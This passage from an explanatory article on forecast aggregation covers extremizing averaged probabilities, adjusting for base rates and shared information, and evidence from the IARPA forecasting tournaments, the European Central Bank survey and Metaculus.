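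An average of 0.56 now counts as evidence against the statement, because it is below the prior of 0.7. Their formula subtracts the log odds of the prior from the log odds of the average, multiplies the difference by a factor, and adds the result to the log odds of the average. With a factor of 2, it turns 0.56 into 0.27, whereas the same adjustment away from 0.5 would turn it into 0.67.

In the data, the method moved the estimates for 433 of the 473 false statements in the right direction, but it also moved those for 167 of the 437 true statements in the wrong direction, up from 21. The overall share that moved the right way rose from 69% to 77%, and the adjusted estimates were better calibrated than averages extremized from 0.5. This overall gain is smaller than the gain for false statements alone, and a decision maker mainly worried about missing true events might not want the method.

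### Base rates far from 0.5

Judges can also have good reason to start from a prior far from 0.5. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30, the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the average should go up. Moving it toward the nearer end of the scale would lower it instead.

The mistake can be large. Suppose the base rate is 0.2 and three judges with separate evidence all say 0.4. Each judge's evidence has raised the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, which multiplies them by 8/3. Multiplying the base-rate odds by 8/3 three times gives odds of 4.7 to 1, a probability of 0.83. Extremizing 0.4 away from 0.5 by a factor of 3 gives 0.23, barely above the base rate.

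For J judges with separate evidence, the general rule is

combined log odds = sum of the judges' log odds − (J − 1) × log odds of the base rate.

The subtraction is needed because every judge has already included the base rate in her estimate, and it should count only once. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, regard this repeated counting as the basic reason why averages need extremizing. The base rate also matters in an example of Satopää's, in which one doctor reads a patient's scan, another reads a blood test, and both put the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. He concludes that the combined probability must be higher than 0.9. It is 0.95 if 80% of such patients are healthy, but it stays at 0.9 if 90% are, because then neither test has added any information.

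In the published version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) define extremizing as a move away from the base rate. They call making an average less extreme "antiextremizing", and one of the conditions they identify as favouring it is that the judges share information. In an example from the 2019 version, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, they consider every default rate equally likely. Each then sees the records of two past borrowers. One expert sees two defaults and says 0.75, and the other sees one default and says 0.5, so the average is 0.625. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the correct estimate is 0.67, so the average is too cautious. If one of the defaulters was in both samples, there were only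 three borrowers and two defaults. The correct estimate is then 0.60, and the average is too extreme.

Antiextremizing can also be called for when the estimates fall on both sides of the base rate, which the authors call bracketing, even if the evidence is entirely separate. With a base rate of 0.2 and two judges at 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.25, but the rule for separate evidence gives 0.23, which is closer to the base rate. The direction of the adjustment depends partly on the kind of average. Averaging the judges' log odds gives 0.21, which has to be moved away from the base rate to reach 0.23.

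On several public data sets, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and much more often when there was bracketing. It is unclear how far these percentages apply to people, because the two data sets in the 2019 version, on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, contained forecasts by statistical and machine-learning algorithms, which often pick up the same patterns from the same training data. But bracketing is easy to check for in any group using only the estimates and a base rate, without knowing what evidence the judges had.

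## How forecasting tournaments and later crowd forecasts used these ideas

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, began a four-year series of forecasting tournaments called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five research teams recruited volunteers, asked them to estimate the probabilities of world events, and sent IARPA a combined forecast for each question every day. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores, which gave the teams a strong reason to find the best way to combine estimates.

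Budescu and Wallsten belonged to the team that built the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), and they described it in a 2012 paper with Warnaar, Merkle and eight others. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a rival team, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the Good Judgment Project was so much more accurate than the other four teams that IARPA stopped funding those teams after the second year.

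Both teams adopted the correction from the earlier work more than the explanation for it. Baron, Mellers and colleagues, of the Good Judgment Project, extremized with the formula that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu had used in 1994. The ACES researchers cited the 1997 and 2000 papers but left out the theory's underlying model of the individual judge, because their main aim was accuracy. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) cites the 1997 paper for a different point, that simple averages usually outperform complex models.

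One condition of the theorem on underconfident averages is that each judge is calibrated, and the volunteers nearly were. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. Overconfidence was only about 3%, and about 1% among people who had worked in teams and received an hour of training. Averages of such forecasts should therefore be too cautious when the forecasters know different things.

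### Correcting estimates before or after averaging

Brandon Turner, Mark Steyvers, Edgar Merkle, Budescu and Wallsten compared several corrections in *Forecast aggregation via recalibration* (2014). Their data came from 1,401 ACES volunteers and 176 questions, all of which asked whether something would happen by a certain date. Each correction used the linear log odds function,

new log odds = γ × old log odds + τ.

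The researchers fitted the multiplier γ and the shift τ to 90% of the questions and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this until every question had been used for testing.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | about 0.153 | |
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
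| Correct, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each judge differently, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Correct each judge differently, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Turner and his co-authors preferred the fourth method, which beat the plain average on 86% of the questions. Correcting each judge separately produced a slightly better mean score but did worse than the common correction on 131 of the 176 questions. Some volunteers had answered only one question, which provides little evidence about their personal biases.

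They concluded that correcting before averaging works better for log odds. But if all judges receive the same γ and τ, the order makes no difference on this scale, because the mean of the corrected log odds is γ times the mean log odds, plus τ. The order can matter only when averaging probabilities, and there it had little effect. The advantage of the preferred method must therefore come from using log odds. The size of that advantage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for averaging probabilities and then correcting ran from 8.8% to 35.4%.

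The 26.7% also reflects more than the benefit of extremizing. For the preferred method, the fitted γ was only 1.16, while τ was −0.70. Together they turn an estimate of 0.3 into 0.16, 0.5 into 0.33 and 0.9 into 0.86. γ alone would have moved 0.3 only to 0.27. The volunteers had overestimated how often the status quo would change, so much of the correction consisted of lowering their estimates. Turner and his co-authors therefore limited their conclusion to forecasts of whether the status quo will change within a set time.

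### How large the factor should be

The Good Judgment Project's best-known formula, which has no τ, averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a single factor. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) described it in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. They tested it on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used alternatives. *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post that summarises the paper, lists the mean and the median among those alternatives and gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the factor that minimizes the Brier score. An average of 0.7 becomes 0.73 at the low end of that range and 0.97 at the high end.

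Many people now use an extremizing factor of about 2. In a 2015 book, Tetlock described the last step of the winning method as moving a forecast of 70% to, say, 85%, or one of 30% to 15%, which corresponds to a factor of 2.05. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses a factor of 2 on the recommendation of Satopää and his co-authors. But the tournament data did not support a single factor for every group. Han and Budescu note in their review of this work that Mellers and colleagues found some cases where the best factor was below 1, and that Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than non-experts'.

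The right extremizing factor also depends on how a tournament rewards its forecasters. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a Brier score weighted by participation rate can reward people for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Extremizing the average of such reports would exaggerate them a second time.

Some writers have applied the tournament's factor far outside its original setting. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* asks readers to imagine ten essays that all put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence within 20 years at about 20%. It advises them to lower their own estimate, perhaps to 10% or 7%, assuming the ten essays draw on different sources and perspectives. This could be wrong because essays on the same question may rely on much the same evidence, in which case the estimate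 should stay near 20%. If the evidence is separate, whether the estimate should rise or fall depends on the probabilities the reader and the essayists started from. If they all started at 5%, two essays with separate evidence that each arrive at 20% justify a probability of 54%.

### Using yesterday's factor tomorrow

A factor fitted to past questions is useful only if it also improves forecasts of new ones. Han and Budescu tested this on the 2001 to 2017 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ninety-nine experts took part at least once. They forecast inflation, economic growth and unemployment by dividing 100% among a set of ranges, such as inflation between 2.0% and 2.4%. The researchers had roughly 10,000 usable forecasts for each indicator.

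They extended the usual extremizing formula to forecasts of this kind. Their version moves each probability away from 1/C, where C is the number of ranges, instead of away from 0.5. A factor above 1 makes the forecast more concentrated, and a factor below 1 spreads it out. They measured accuracy with a form of the Brier score that penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

First they found the factor that would have been best for each forecast, given what happened. These factors improved the score by an average of 57% for inflation, 45% for growth and 57% for unemployment. They point out that no forecaster could achieve this in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome. The median factors were 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so more than half of the inflation and unemployment forecasts were too concentrated. The best factor also varied greatly between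 experts on the same question. For inflation in 2001, it was 0.62 for one expert and 3.91 for another.

They then ran a realistic test by estimating a factor from the experts' mean forecast in an earlier period and applying it to later forecasts.

| Forecast for | Inflation: before → after | Growth: before → after | Unemployment: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
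| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the scores improved by about a third, and 79% of the individual forecasts became more accurate. For longer horizons, the correction nearly always made the forecasts less accurate, likely because a forecaster looking five years ahead can learn only from forecasts made at least five years ago, and the economy may have changed since. The study corrected individual experts' forecasts, so it tests whether a correction factor based on past forecasts works on later ones, not whether averages are too cautious.

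### A factor that needs no past data

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor from theory in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). As in the case of separate information, each expert sees part of the evidence, and the average should move away from the shared prior. They looked for the factor with the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that each additional expert adds less information than the one before, but did not model how people form their estimates.

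For n experts, the factor is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. In one of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, both flips land heads, and both experts estimate the chance at 2/3. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. Multiplying the distance between 2/3 and the prior of 1/2 by 1.29 moves the estimate to about 0.72. This is closer to 3/4 than the plain average, but still falls short because the factor also has to protect against less favourable cases.

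With 100 experts, the guaranteed improvement on the prior is only about 2.6% of what someone with all their evidence could achieve, compared with 1.9% for the plain average.

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) tried Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He applied it to log odds, although they had derived it for estimates of quantities. All the methods in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

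| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 |
| Mean of probabilities, best factor in hindsight (1.60) | 0.112 |
| Mean of log odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Mean of log odds, Neyman's factor, away from 0.5 | 0.111 |
| Mean of log odds, Neyman's factor, away from 0.36 | 0.106 |

Neyman's factor, which was chosen without using any outcomes, did as well as one chosen in hindsight. The method in the last row did use outcomes, because 0.36 is the share of these questions that resolved as "yes". A factor of 1.73 lowers an average of 0.3 to 0.19 when extremizing away from 0.5, but only to 0.26 when extremizing away from 0.36. Sevilla was more hesitant to recommend the second version, and did so only where the share of "yes" outcomes is fairly stable.

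The table also bears on the dispute over whether to average probabilities or log odds. When there are more than two possible outcomes, averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert assigns 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. On Metaculus, log odds clearly did better than probabilities before any extremizing, but the difference almost disappeared once each was extremized by its best factor. Log odds seem to have done better there mostly because averaging them usually produces a more extreme result.

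Simon M, whose script Sevilla adapted, doubted that extremizing would keep working. One can nearly always find a factor that would have improved past forecasts, and the Metaculus crowd had gone from 22% underconfident before 2020 to only 4% afterwards, by Simon M's measure. Repeatedly choosing the best factor for the latest 100 questions and applying it to later ones gave a result barely distinguishable from the plain mean of log odds over about 200 questions.

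Simon M also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's estimates. The theory supports this objection, because someone who sees the crowd's forecast before making her own has already taken in part of what the others know. This moves the group towards the case of shared information, where the right extremizing factor is 1. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data. A co-author of the theoretical paper also suggested extremizing less when the forecasts are close together, because the experts probably share more information. Like the partial-information model, this approach can treat random error as separate evidence.

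### Bias, information and noise

The tournaments showed which methods were most accurate, but accuracy alone does not explain why a method works. Satopää and colleagues studied why in their paper on the bias-information-noise model, using four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They cite the 1994 paper by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu among earlier research on how such methods improve accuracy.

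As in the partial-information model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant evidence, Z*, is positive. But a judge's own sum, Z, also includes irrelevant signals that she mistakes for evidence. The model then defines

- bias as the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information as the covariance of Z and Z*;
- noise as the variance of Z minus that covariance.

Noise here corresponds to random error in the 1997 theory, except that it need not be independent across judges. The same irrelevant signal can mislead two judges, and averaging will not remove an error they share.

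The table shows how each method changed the accuracy of forecasters who worked alone and had no training.

| Method | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Worse | Slightly worse | Better |
| Median or trimmed mean | Little change | Slightly worse | Better |
| Mean on the probit scale | Little change | Little change | Better |
| Probit mean, corrected using past outcomes | Better | Better | Better |
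| Regularized Bayesian aggregator | Better | Better | Better |
| Prediction market | Better | Better | Better |

A month before the outcome, taking the mean of the probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. The mean was still pulled towards 0.5 in larger crowds. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Markets increased the information in forecasts more than any other method that used no past outcomes, though this comparison is based on one year of data.

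Satopää's regularized Bayesian aggregator estimates from a single set of forecasts how much of the disagreement is noise. It treats very large disagreements as a sign of noise, attributes part of the rest to separate information, and usually extremizes the probit mean. To see when this helps, the researchers assembled crowds of ten forecasters, mixing members of one team, who could discuss their forecasts, with people who worked alone. The aggregator was more accurate than the probit mean when most of the forecasters worked alone. When nearly all of them came from the same team, the probit mean was more accurate, because the aggregator treated their remaining noise as separate information. The results show the distinction between shared and separate information in real forecasts, though a team may also differ from a collection of individuals in other ways.

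The results were similar for superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants, who worked together in teams. Among the methods that didn't use past outcomes, none was significantly better than the others, and simple averaging was enough. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the remaining disagreement between superforecasters was noise.

Extremizing also reduced a bias in the individual forecasts, which were too close to 0.5 on questions with a distant outcome. This benefit has little to do with pooling knowledge. Since "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, the finding is similar to the one from ACES, whose volunteers expected too much change. Where extremizing works by correcting such a bias, its benefit should shrink as forecasters become better calibrated, even if they still know different things.

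An organisation can change what its forecasters know instead of adjusting the average to suit them. Satopää and colleagues describe an electronics company that set up a team to collect information from its finance, operations and marketing departments, so that every department based its demand forecast on the same information. The forecasts should then differ mostly because of noise, which averaging can remove. For distant events, where few people have private knowledge, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving all the forecasters the relevant base rates and then averaging their estimates on the probit scale.
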